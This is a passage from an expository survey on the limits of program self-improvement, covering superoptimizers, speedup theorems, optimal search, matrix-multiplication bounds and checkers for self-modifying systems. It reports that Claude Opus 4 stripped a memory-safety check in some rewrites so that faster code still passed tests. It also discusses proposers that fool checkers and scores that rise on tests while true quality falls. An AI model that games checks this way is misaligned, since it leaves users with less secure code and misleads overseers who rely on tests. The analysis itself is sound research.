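Building those applications with Minotaur took 2,337 minutes, compared with 3 for LLVM alone, though a repeat build that reused stored results also took about 3. Minotaur examined 109,177 fragments and improved 2,683 of them. Liu and colleagues also tested larger fragments from a different collection of code. The number of improvements rose with fragment size up to a point, then fell because the solver timed out on more of the fragments.

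### AlphaDev and AlphaTensor

In 2023 Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, which writes short sorting routines one instruction at a time. A neural network suggests which instructions to try, and it learns from a score that rewards correct and fast programs. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the previous best, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. LLVM's C++ library now includes such routines. They made sorting up to 70% faster for sequences of five items but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. A long sort uses the short routines only on small pieces and spends most of its time on other work, so the overall gain is small, as Amdahl's law predicts.

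AlphaTensor, from 2022, searched for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. Each method is an algebraic identity, which makes an exact check easy. To multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one, AlphaTensor found a method with 76 multiplications, where the best known had 80. For two 4 × 4 matrices it needed 47 instead of 49, though only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. (A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a method with 48 that works for ordinary numbers.)

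A small saving in the 4 × 4 case can lower the growth rate for large matrices. One can cut each large matrix into 16 blocks, apply the 4 × 4 method with the blocks as entries, and multiply the blocks themselves in the same way. The saving then recurs at every level, so the number of multiplications for n × n matrices grows as about n^2.78 instead of n^2.81. Mathematicians already knew methods with lower exponents, but these are impractical. The search covers only a problem of fixed size, and the superlinear gain comes from the recursion people built around it.

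### Language models as superoptimizers

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave language models whole programs, including loops. The programs came from programming contests and averaged about 130 lines of assembly. Each model received the C source and GCC's output at its highest standard optimization setting, and had to write faster assembly. Wei and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning and called the result SuperCoder. The reward was the speedup, or zero if the answer failed any test. The table gives results on 200 programs not used in training. A wrong or slower answer counts as a speedup of 1, because a user could keep GCC's version.

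| Model | Answers that passed all tests | Average speedup over GCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6.0% | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 1.10 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 |

When SuperCoder generated eight versions of each program and kept the fastest correct one, its average speedup rose to 1.93. These gains are much larger than Minotaur's, but the baselines are very different. Contest entries are small programs that nobody has tuned, whereas engineers have spent years making SPEC's applications compile well. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

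The correctness check is also weaker, because no exact checker can handle code with such complex loops. Wei and colleagues relied instead on about nine tests per program, which covered 96% of the lines and 87% of the branches. In roughly a quarter of its successful rewrites, Claude Opus 4 removed a safety check that stops a program if something has overwritten part of its memory. The resulting code is faster and passes the tests, but it is easier to attack and, by a strict standard, doesn't preserve the program's meaning.

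Because the models rewrite loops, they could in principle change how fast a program's running time grows with its input. In one example, Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a number's binary form with a single processor instruction. The number has at most 64 bits, so the speedup is still a constant factor. Wei and colleagues timed each program on fixed tests, which can't show whether any of the other gains grow with the input.

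The models also depended on the compiler they were meant to outperform. Given only the C source, SuperCoder produced no programs that compiled.

### Running a superoptimizer on its own code

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a superoptimizer improved its own code and then searched with the faster version. The closest is an experiment in which Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper, a superoptimizer that runs inside LLVM, to compile LLVM and the compiler Clang. The experiment left out the separate solver that does Souper's searching. The new Clang was 4.4% smaller but compiled programs about 2% more slowly. They could not explain the slowdown, since replacing a calculation with a constant should help. A build that also used information about which branches the program had taken failed 92 of about 17,000 tests. They suspected hidden faults in LLVM's own code but had not confirmed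 this.

Suppose the experiment had gone better and a superoptimizer had made itself faster. If it searches all sequences up to a fixed length, it would, like the toy transformer Trim, find the same replacements as before, only sooner. If it searches for a fixed time, it could search further, and the question is how much further.

Take a superoptimizer for which each extra instruction multiplies the search by 100. In a day it can check 100⁶ candidates, or a trillion, which covers every sequence of six instructions. It now optimizes its own inner loop and becomes ten times as fast. In a day it can check ten trillion candidates, which is 100^6.5, so the gain is half an instruction. In practice that means it can try a tenth of the sequences of length 7. In general,

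extra length = log(speedup) / log(choices per instruction)

A hundredfold speedup gains one instruction, and a millionfold speedup gains three.

Searching longer programs might reveal new improvements to the superoptimizer's own code, which would make it faster again. Suppose, generously, that each additional instruction of search length doubles its speed. The first half instruction then makes it 1.41 times as fast, which adds another 0.075 of an instruction to the search length. That adds a further 0.011, and the total approaches 0.59 of an instruction. For the gains not to shrink with each round, each additional instruction would have to make the superoptimizer at least 100 times as fast.

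Real superoptimizers would gain little from speeding themselves up. Bansal and Aiken's sped up full applications by at most about 5%, and each extra instruction made its search about 2,600 times as large. A superoptimizer that became 5% faster could therefore search sequences only about 0.006 of an instruction longer in the same time.

LLVM's developers have added several of Minotaur's optimizations to LLVM, so programs compiled with LLVM, including later versions of Minotaur, can now benefit from them. But gains made through the compiler tend to diminish. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that each time developers adopt one of Souper's suggestions, Souper has less left to find.

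### Making the search smaller

Reducing the number of choices per instruction helps much more than searching faster. If the superoptimizer in the example could rule out all but 10 of the 100 choices for each instruction, the same trillion candidates would cover 12 instructions instead of six.

Massalin's results illustrate the difference. Suppose the early and late versions both ran for five hours (the paper is less precise). At 40 candidates a second, the early version could check 720,000, enough for three instructions with about 90 choices for each. The late version tested candidates 1,250 times as fast, so it could check 900 million, which is still too few for five instructions with 90 choices each. For it to reach 12 instructions, the number of choices for each must have fallen to between five and six. So most of the extra length came from having fewer choices to search, not from faster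 testing.

Massalin reduced the choices partly by hand, by leaving out most of the processor's instructions, but the superoptimizer itself could do part of the reduction. A shortest program can't contain a piece that has a shorter equivalent, so every wasteful sequence found in a short search rules out many candidates in longer ones. Bansal and Aiken found that this feedback had a modest effect. When they optimized for size, using a table of the best two-instruction sequences increased the reduction in the length-3 search from a factor of 52 to a factor of 60. The shortcut isn't generally valid when the goal is speed, because the time an instruction takes depends on its neighbours.

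A program that learns which candidates to propose can shrink the search much further, but it no longer guarantees that it has missed nothing. *Learning to superoptimize programs*, a 2016 workshop paper, trains the probabilities with which STOKE chooses its random changes to get the lowest expected cost within a fixed number of steps.

SuperCoder suggests how much a better proposer can help. Before training, the Qwen model needed eight attempts per program to reach about the speedup that SuperCoder got with one, so training helped roughly as much as making the search eight times faster. With eight attempts per program, SuperCoder reached a speedup of 1.93.

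The argument about Trim doesn't apply here, because training changes the function that the superoptimizer computes. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each program eight times, then trained it to imitate the best attempts. This raised its speedup on a single attempt from 1.10 to 1.39. This process could be repeated, with the improved model searching again to supply better examples, but they did not test whether the gains would continue.

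Speedups for a fixed task must eventually stop. A better way of proposing candidate programs might find the four-instruction sign function in a few attempts, but Massalin's exhaustive search found no shorter version.

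## Whether a fastest program exists and can be found

A superoptimizer can find the best short instruction sequence by trying every one, but no such search works for programs with loops, which must handle inputs of every size. For some functions, no fastest program exists.

### Functions with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, proved in 1967, shows that some functions have no fastest program. For any margin one chooses, there is a function for which every program is slower than some other program by that margin. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a blog post on Blum's work, uses a logarithm as the margin, so that whenever one program solves the problem in t(n) steps, another solves it in log t(n) steps. If the first takes 2^65,536 steps on some large input, the second may take 65,536 and a third only 16.

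In general, for every computable function R there is a computable function f such that every program P for f has a rival program Q for f with

R(time of Q on x) ≤ time of P on x

for all but finitely many inputs x. Setting R(t) = 2^t gives the logarithmic example. The theorem has to allow exceptions, because a running time is a whole number of steps and can't keep shrinking on the same input. Each faster program may overtake the previous one only from a later input onwards.

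Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, gives a short proof. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and pick a function h that grows extremely fast. Then define f so that only slow programs can compute it. To find f(x), take each program j from 0 to x that was not crossed off at an earlier input, and run it on x for at most h(x − j) steps. Cross off the programs that finish, and let f(x) be one more than the largest of their outputs. No crossed-off program computes f, because its output on that input was wrong. A program j that does compute f is therefore never crossed off, so it takes more than h(x − j) steps on every input x from j onwards.

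Most of this work goes into the programs with low numbers, which have the longest time limits. But a program can be crossed off only once, so from some input onwards none of the programs 0 to j is crossed off, and running them is pointless. A faster program for f looks up the answers before that point in a table, and after it runs only the programs from j + 1 upwards. Its longest time limit is h(x − j − 1), while the limit for program j is h(x − j). If h grows fast enough, this makes the new program faster than program j by the chosen margin, even with overheads. The new program also has a number, so the same step produces a program faster than it.

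Ignoring overheads, suppose that h takes the values 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536 for the inputs 0 to 4. If program 3 computes f, it needs more than 2^65,536 steps on input 7, and 2^65,536 has almost 20,000 digits. On the same input, the version that leaves out programs 0 to 3 runs each of the others for at most 65,536 steps.

### Faster programs that no procedure can find

The proof does not provide a method for speeding up any given program for f, though van Emde Boas warns that newcomers often read it that way. It never gives the length of the table. Finding where the table can end requires knowing the last input at which any of the programs 0 to j gets crossed off, but some are never crossed off, and there is no general way to tell which. If the table is too short, the program that uses it gives wrong answers.

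The new program could instead store how many of the programs 0 to j will ever be crossed off, and stop running them once that many have been crossed off. For programs 0 to 3 the count is between 0 and 4, so one of five candidates is the faster program. If the stored count is too low, the program makes mistakes, and if it is too high, the program never stops doing the unnecessary work. Again, no general method can identify the right candidate.

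Blum proved in 1971 that, if the margin is large enough, no procedure can take an arbitrary program for f and return one that is faster by that margin. His 1967 paper had a related result, that no program can produce a list of programs for f that includes, for every program for f, one that is faster by a large margin. This is because running everything on the list in parallel would give a program for f that nothing on the list could beat by much. Blum at first thought that this result also ruled out a speedup procedure, but he corrected himself in the 1971 paper.

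The result about lists applies to repeated self-improvement, because a program for f that kept producing faster versions of itself would generate such a list. However long it ran, there would be much faster programs for f that it never produced.

These results may not matter for practical computing, partly because the faster program might only become faster on inputs beyond 10^1000. A long enough table of answers would make it fast on smaller inputs too, but then nobody can predict how big the program will be. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that one can't in general bound both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is still slow. The functions are also artificial, and Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that a set built in this way would encode an interesting mathematical theory.

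A weaker kind of speedup does occur in more natural problems. The argument for it starts with an artificial problem, designed so that any program that solves it uses a great deal of memory on every input beginning with the program's own text. The right answer for all those inputs is yes, so a patch that checks for this text and immediately answers yes saves almost all of that memory. But the patched program has a new text, so it wastes memory on a new family of inputs. A procedure can keep patching forever, and each patch helps only with inputs that begin with the previous version's text.

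Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer translated this problem into the question of whether a given regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) leaves out any string. If the expressions may include a squaring operation, every program that answers this question uses exponential memory on infinitely many inputs that some other program handles with very little memory.

### Constant factors on two kinds of machine

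Blum's theorem holds for every reasonable model of a computer. For constant factors, the answer depends on the model. Hartmanis and Stearns, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, showed that one can speed up a Turing machine by any constant factor. In a modern form of the theorem, a machine with at least two tapes that takes f(n) steps has an equivalent that takes at most

f(n)/c + 2n + 3

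steps, for any c. If the original takes 1,000n steps and c is 100, the new machine takes 12n + 3.

The construction packs several neighbouring tape cells into one. If the original machine uses two symbols, a cell that holds ten of the old cells needs 2^10, or 1,024, symbols. The new machine reads ten old cells at once and does several old steps in one. Packing 100 cells takes about 10^30 symbols, all of which the machine's rules have to cover. In the theorem, each step counts as one regardless of the number of symbols. Real hardware needs more circuitry to distinguish more symbols, so the speedup is mostly a result of how steps are counted.

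In 1993 Neil Jones proved that constant factors matter in a small programming language with a fixed set of basic operations. There is a constant b such that, for every a, some problem is solvable in a × b × n steps but not in a × n. If b were 100, some problem would be solvable in 1,000n steps, but no optimization could produce a program that solves it in 10n.

His proof resembles the halting argument. The language has a self-interpreter that slows every program down by at most the same constant factor. Using it, one can write a program D that takes a program p, runs p on p's own text for a × n steps, and gives the opposite answer if p finishes. D takes at most a × b × n steps. Suppose some program solved the same problem as D in a × n steps. Given its own text, it would finish in time, and D would then give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. The argument fails for Turing machines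 because a single interpreter with a fixed set of symbols can't run machines that use ever more symbols with the same bounded slowdown.

### Running every program at once

If a fastest program exists, one way to get close to its speed is to run all possible programs. Leonid Levin published a method of this kind in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them.

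Levin's search runs every program in parallel, giving a program of length l bits a share 2^(−l) of the total time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct one. For any program p that solves the problem,

time of search ≤ 2^l × (time of p + time to check its answer)

The factor 2^l depends on p but not on the size of the input, so the search is as fast as any program, even an undiscovered one, up to a constant factor. That factor is about a million if the best program is 20 bits long, but about 7 × 10^240 if it is 100 characters, or 800 bits. If the 800-bit program runs in one second, the search could take up to about 7 × 10^240 seconds under this bound, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

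Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removes most of the multiplicative factor and extends the idea to problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm starts from a known program or an exact specification, and runs three processes:

1. The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p computes the required function within a time bound t, and puts each such pair on a list.
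2. The second also gets 10%. It works out the bounds on the list for the current input, to find which program promises to be fastest.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the most promising program for 1 step, then restarts with 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever the second process finds a better one.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c

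where

d = 40 × 2^(length of p + length of t)

c ≈ 40 × 2^(length of proof + 1) × (length of proof)²

up to a constant factor in c. Since working out a time bound usually takes far less time than running the program, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the best provable program on large enough inputs.

Suppose that p has 1,000 bits, its time bound has 100, and the proof has 10,000, which is about 1,250 characters of text. Then d is about 5 × 10^332 and c is about 10^3,020. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, so these terms rule out any guaranteed speedup over it until the matrices have more than 10^1,006 rows. Even for an unrealistically short proof of 300 bits, c would be about 10^97.

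This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because Hutter's algorithm is optimal only among programs that come with a proof of correctness and a time bound. The next section covers how much this requirement excludes.

### What "optimal up to a constant" leaves open

By the usual standard of complexity theory, Hutter's algorithm can be sped up by at most a factor of five, yet it is among the worst ways to solve a problem on any input that could exist in practice. This is possible because the standard ignores constants, and on inputs of limited size any speedup is at most a constant.

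On lists of up to a million items, for example, the n log n sorting method is at most about 50,000 times as fast as the n² one. That difference is too small to matter in a theorem that allows a factor of 10^240. The speedups described in earlier sections for specializers, compilers and superoptimizers are smaller still. So an algorithm can be optimal in this sense and still leave room for speedups as large as any of these.

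The huge constants come from searching blindly. Hutter suggested that a better theorem prover could reduce them. If a prover writes the 10,000-bit proof one bit at a time and picks each bit correctly with probability 0.999, it gets the whole proof right about once in 22,000 attempts, while blind search has about 10^3,010 candidates. As in superoptimization, better guesses can speed up a search enormously without changing a growth rate.

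### Why no perfect optimizing compiler can exist

A perfect optimizing compiler would turn every program into the fastest equivalent one. Blum's theorem rules this out because some functions have no fastest program. Van Emde Boas compares such a compiler to a machine that mechanically proves the consistency of mathematics. A compiler that finds the fastest program whenever one exists is also impossible, because it would solve the halting problem.

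Take any program P and write a new program Q around it:

```
Q(n) = run P for n steps
       if P has stopped, return 1
       otherwise return 0
```

If P never stops, Q returns 0 for every n, and the fastest equivalent program returns 0 immediately without reading n. If P does stop, Q returns 1 for large enough n, so no program can compute Q's output without reading n. Someone with a perfect compiler could therefore find out whether P ever stops by compiling Q and checking whether the resulting program reads n.

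The same argument shows that there is no best compiler. Any correct compiler must leave the simulation in some Q whose P never stops, even though "return 0" would do. Its developers could improve the compiler by adding a rule for that program, but the new compiler would fail on another. Compilers can therefore keep improving forever, but the argument doesn't show that the later improvements would be useful.

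### Lower bounds for particular problems

General theorems about all programs therefore place almost no limit on practical speed. The strongest limits come from proofs that every program for a particular problem needs some minimum number of steps.

Sorting has a simple lower bound. A list of n different items can be in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and a sorting program has to distinguish all of them. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A million items therefore require at least 18.5 million comparisons. The n log n method needs at most about 20 million, so no other method could reduce that number by more than about 8%. The bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items, and a program that sorts numbers by their digits can work without comparisons.

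The best possible running time for matrix multiplication was much harder to determine. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications to multiply two n × n matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2 × 2 blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, takes about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. By 2024 researchers had shown that it was at most about 2.371, and it can't be less than 2 because the answer has n² entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that it was exactly 2, though he saw no strong argument for that. He had not expected proving that it was greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

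On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof also implies that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The table shows what this means for matrices with 10,000 rows.

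| Method | Multiplications |
| --- | --- |
| Textbook | 1 trillion |
| Strassen | about 170 billion |
| Proven minimum | 500 million |

At this size, then, no method can use fewer than one two-thousandth of the textbook method's multiplications, whoever or whatever designs it.

The proof, in OpenAI's preprint, is by contradiction. It uses networks of simple components that test whether the words in a list are all different. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to shrink these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than the minimum size established by a separate theorem.

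An algorithm that approaches the exponent of matrix multiplication exists. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) builds one from a trick for getting c + 2 products of polynomials out of c slightly longer multiplications. His formula for the exponents this construction can approach gives 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000.

Matrix multiplication methods can be improved forever. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Yu, 2024) describes a procedure that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1982. It takes any method for multiplying blocks of a fixed size and returns a method for much larger blocks with a lower exponent. Unlike Blum's speedups, these improvements can be computed. But the exponent can never fall below 9/4, so the gains from repeating the procedure must shrink towards zero.

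### Two supposed limits that fell

Proofs like this are rare, and computer scientists often work with assumed limits instead. Two of the best known concerned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, which the standard method does in about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced these step counts only by factors smaller than any power of n, so researchers hypothesized that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible.

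In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

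Both problems reduce to a third, which amounts to multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product are wanted. Ordinary fast methods compute every entry, but the new algorithm starts from a method of Coppersmith's and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Most fast methods mix the entries together too thoroughly for this to save much. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried leaving out operations in other methods, without success.

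Researchers originally worked out the reductions to show that the third problem was hard. A reduction turns a fast program for problem B into a fast program for problem A, so if A seems to have no fast program, B probably has none either. The same reductions later allowed a single discovery to speed up a whole network of problems. No one has yet refuted the hypothesis about satisfiability, a basic problem in logic.

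Both problems also had proven lower bounds, which still hold. For example, a program for 3SUM needs about n² steps if it can only test whether combinations of three of the numbers are positive, negative or zero. The new algorithm avoids this bound by using other operations, much as sorting by digits avoids the bound on sorting by comparisons. A proven limit therefore applies only to programs restricted to the operations it covers. If a limit is only assumed, it may just reflect which methods people have tried.

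The gains are tiny. If the hidden constants were equal, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the steps only on a list of about 10^376 numbers. For shortest paths, halving the steps would require a network of about 10^602 points.

### Exponents and running times

A better exponent may not make a program faster on a real machine. In *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*, Pogue and Nicolici (2025) calculate that Strassen's method needs fewer arithmetic operations than the textbook method for matrices with as few as 16 rows, or 13 in an improved version. Earlier studies on processors and graphics chips found that the matrix size at which it became faster ranged from 896 to 20,000. The operation count omits the time the method spends reading and storing many intermediate matrices.

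Methods with lower exponents do much worse in practice. One method multiplies 12 × 12 blocks with 1,040 multiplications, which gives it an exponent about 0.01 lower than Strassen's. Alman and Yu roughly estimate that its constant factor is 36 times Strassen's, so it would be faster only on matrices with more than 4 × 10^155 rows. They found ways to reduce such constants considerably, but did not claim that the result was practical. Pass calls his algorithm for exponent 9/4 "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

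The methods used in practice are far slower than the lower bound allows, and hardware changes can close some of that gap without an algorithm with a lower exponent. Pogue and Nicolici designed circuits that perform Strassen's extra additions and data movements at the same time as the multiplications. Each level of recursion reduced the number of multipliers by a factor of 8/7, or about 1.14, and two levels worked for matrices as small as 24 × 24.

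## What a program cannot verify or learn from itself

A program that rewrites itself needs a way to tell which rewrites are improvements. Self-improving systems therefore usually work in a loop in which one part proposes a new version and another, the checker, accepts or rejects it. The checker may be a set of tests, a proof checker or a second AI model.

### No checker approves exactly the improvements

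*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checker that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else. In the proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program outputs 0 and therefore scores 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when it scores 1.

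For any checker, one can write a candidate q that does the opposite of what the checker expects:

```
q(0) = run the checker on p and q
       if it accepts q, return 0
       if it rejects q, return 1
```

The checker always either accepts or rejects q, so q always stops. If the checker accepts q, then q returns 0, and the checker has accepted a program that is no better than p. If it rejects q, then q returns 1, and the checker has rejected an improvement.

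The program q needs its own text to run the checker on itself, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem supplies it. For any computable procedure f that turns program texts into program texts, the theorem guarantees a program e that computes the same function as f(e). Here f turns a text e into a program that runs the checker on p and e, then returns the opposite verdict. The theorem therefore guarantees a program q that computes the same function as f(q).

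Rice's theorem, from 1953, gives nearly the same result. No program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. With p fixed, being an improvement on p is a property that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem applies. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this, but their proof also shows what kind of candidate causes trouble, namely one that is good if the checker rejects it and bad if the checker accepts it. A proposer that can predict the checker's verdicts could produce such a candidate.

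The score depends only on the function a program computes, so the theorem doesn't cover rewrites that only make a program faster. The halting argument against a perfect optimizing compiler sets a similar limit on those rewrites.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the checker

Instead of judging every candidate correctly, a self-improving system could succeed by finding one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. They construct a list whose first entry is a program q that returns 0 if the search picks it and 1 if not, and whose other entries are all copies of p. If the search picks q, then q is not an improvement. If it picks a copy of p or returns nothing, then q is an improvement and the search has missed it.

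The first theorem also rules out a checker that tosses coins, if it halts however the coins fall and is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. Such a checker has only finitely many possible sequences of tosses for each candidate, so a deterministic program could try them all and return the more probable verdict. That verdict would always be right, which the theorem shows is impossible.

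Keeping the checker's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to build the bad candidate, but that candidate still exists. The theorems don't apply to a checker that consults a person.

### Bounded tests and what they miss

The guarantee holds again if the system considers only a finite list of candidates, limits the time spent generating each one, and tests each for a limited number of steps. It can then run every test and pick the first candidate with a better measured score than p. The program q is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to run the entire search within its own time limit. The search takes longer than that, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

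But the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. The table shows their chain for ten tasks. The test has a time limit, but the true score counts every correct answer, however slow.

| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
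| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer and breaks another, and the checker doesn't detect the loss because the broken answer had never counted. No candidate is designed to fool the checker. The example proves that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline at once, so Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget.

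### Proving the method or proving each rewrite

A verified compiler is consistent with the theorem. A single proof covers every program it compiles, so no checker has to judge individual rewrites, but the compiler makes only the changes its rules allow and misses all the others. A checker can easily provide either half of the guarantee alone: it can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting good ones by accepting everything.

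A proof of this kind also doesn't help with a rewrite meant to change what the program computes, such as a better strategy for finding improvements. For those, a checker could require each rewrite to come with its own proof of benefit. Such a checker always gives an answer and, if its proof system is sound, never accepts a rewrite that isn't beneficial, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list all the provable improvements by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the true ones, because that would mean confirming that p never outputs 1, even when p runs forever.

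### The Gödel machine

The best-known design that demands a proof for each rewrite is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and a measure of utility, such as the total reward it can expect in its remaining lifetime. The proof searcher tries out short proof-writing programs, dividing its time among them much as Levin's search does. It looks for a new program and a proof that

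utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the current one

The machine switches as soon as it finds both. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes.

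Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it now is better than waiting. Continuing with the current program includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already takes into account every rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false, and a machine with sound axioms could not prove it. The new program need not be the best one possible, and the machine may never find a rewrite at all.

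Hutter's algorithm has enormous constants that it can never reduce, because its proof searcher is fixed. A Gödel machine could in principle replace a slow proof searcher with a fast one, which would speed up its search for further rewrites. But the original searcher has to find the first proof. If the shortest program that writes this proof is 300 bits long, the search may take about 10^90 times as long as running that program.

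The Gödel machine also ignores any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thinks this is no cause for worry, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". Yet engineers routinely adopt changes because they did well in tests, and so do AI agents that rewrite their own code.

### Trusting a successor

If a rewrite replaces the proof searcher, the machine has to predict what its successor will do, and the successor will act on whatever it proves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trusting such a successor as proving that all its conclusions will be true. If the successor uses the same proof system, the original machine would have to prove that everything its own system proves is true.

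By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A is true" only for statements A that it can already prove. If it could prove this for 0 = 1, it could also prove 0 = 1. An agent therefore cannot prove in its own system that everything a successor proves in that same system is true, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

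An agent that simply assumes its successors are trustworthy can also fail. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, today or later. It reasons that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, so it does not need to press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

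It is less clear how badly the Löbian obstacle affects a Gödel machine, which only has to prove that switching is better than not switching. If both options involve the same proof system, doubts about that system apply to both.

### A proposed threshold

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger machines can build more complex ones. He designed a self-reproducing machine that carried a description of itself, which it followed as instructions and copied into each new machine.

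Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They use the recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the text. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with a unit of this kind. They believe current language models fall short, partly because the models have incomplete access to their own workings, but they say this is a judgement about architecture and does not follow from the theorem alone. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee improvement.

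Ordinary programs can easily access their own complete text. GCC compiles all of its own source code, yet it stops changing after stage 2. An AI system could likewise access its successor's code and training data as files, even if the model can't inspect its own computation while it runs. So if there is a threshold, it probably depends more on whether a system can predict the effects of a change than on whether it can read its own text.

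### Fast self-improvement with a perfect score

Self-improvement can be very fast if the checker is good enough. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, considers a finite set of programs, each of which proposes others in the set with fixed probabilities. A program's score is the average number of proposals it takes to reach the best program from there, so a program scores well if it is good at finding others. The system switches to a proposed program if it has a better score than the current one.

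Wang gives an example with four programs, here called A to D, of which A is the best.

| Current program | Proposes A | Proposes B | Proposes C | Proposes D | Average steps to reach A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| D | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

C alone would take four steps on average to propose A. Switching to B when C proposes it reduces the average to 2.67 steps because B is better at proposing A, so the system gets better at improving itself.

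In simulations with up to about a million randomly generated programs, the average number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. Guessing at random would take about a million steps for the largest set. But Wang had to calculate the scores in advance, which he notes takes longer than trying every program. His result shows how fast the loop could be with a perfect measure of the ability to improve, but leaves open how to get one with less computation.

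### How much complexity a closed program can add

Other arguments against self-improvement concern how much information a program can gain without outside input. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A million zeros have very low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits.

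A deterministic program without input can add very little complexity. Suppose each version of a program outputs the next one. To recreate version n, one needs only the first version and the number n, since running the first version, then its output, and so on, eventually produces it. Therefore

complexity of version n ≤ complexity of version 1 + about log₂ n

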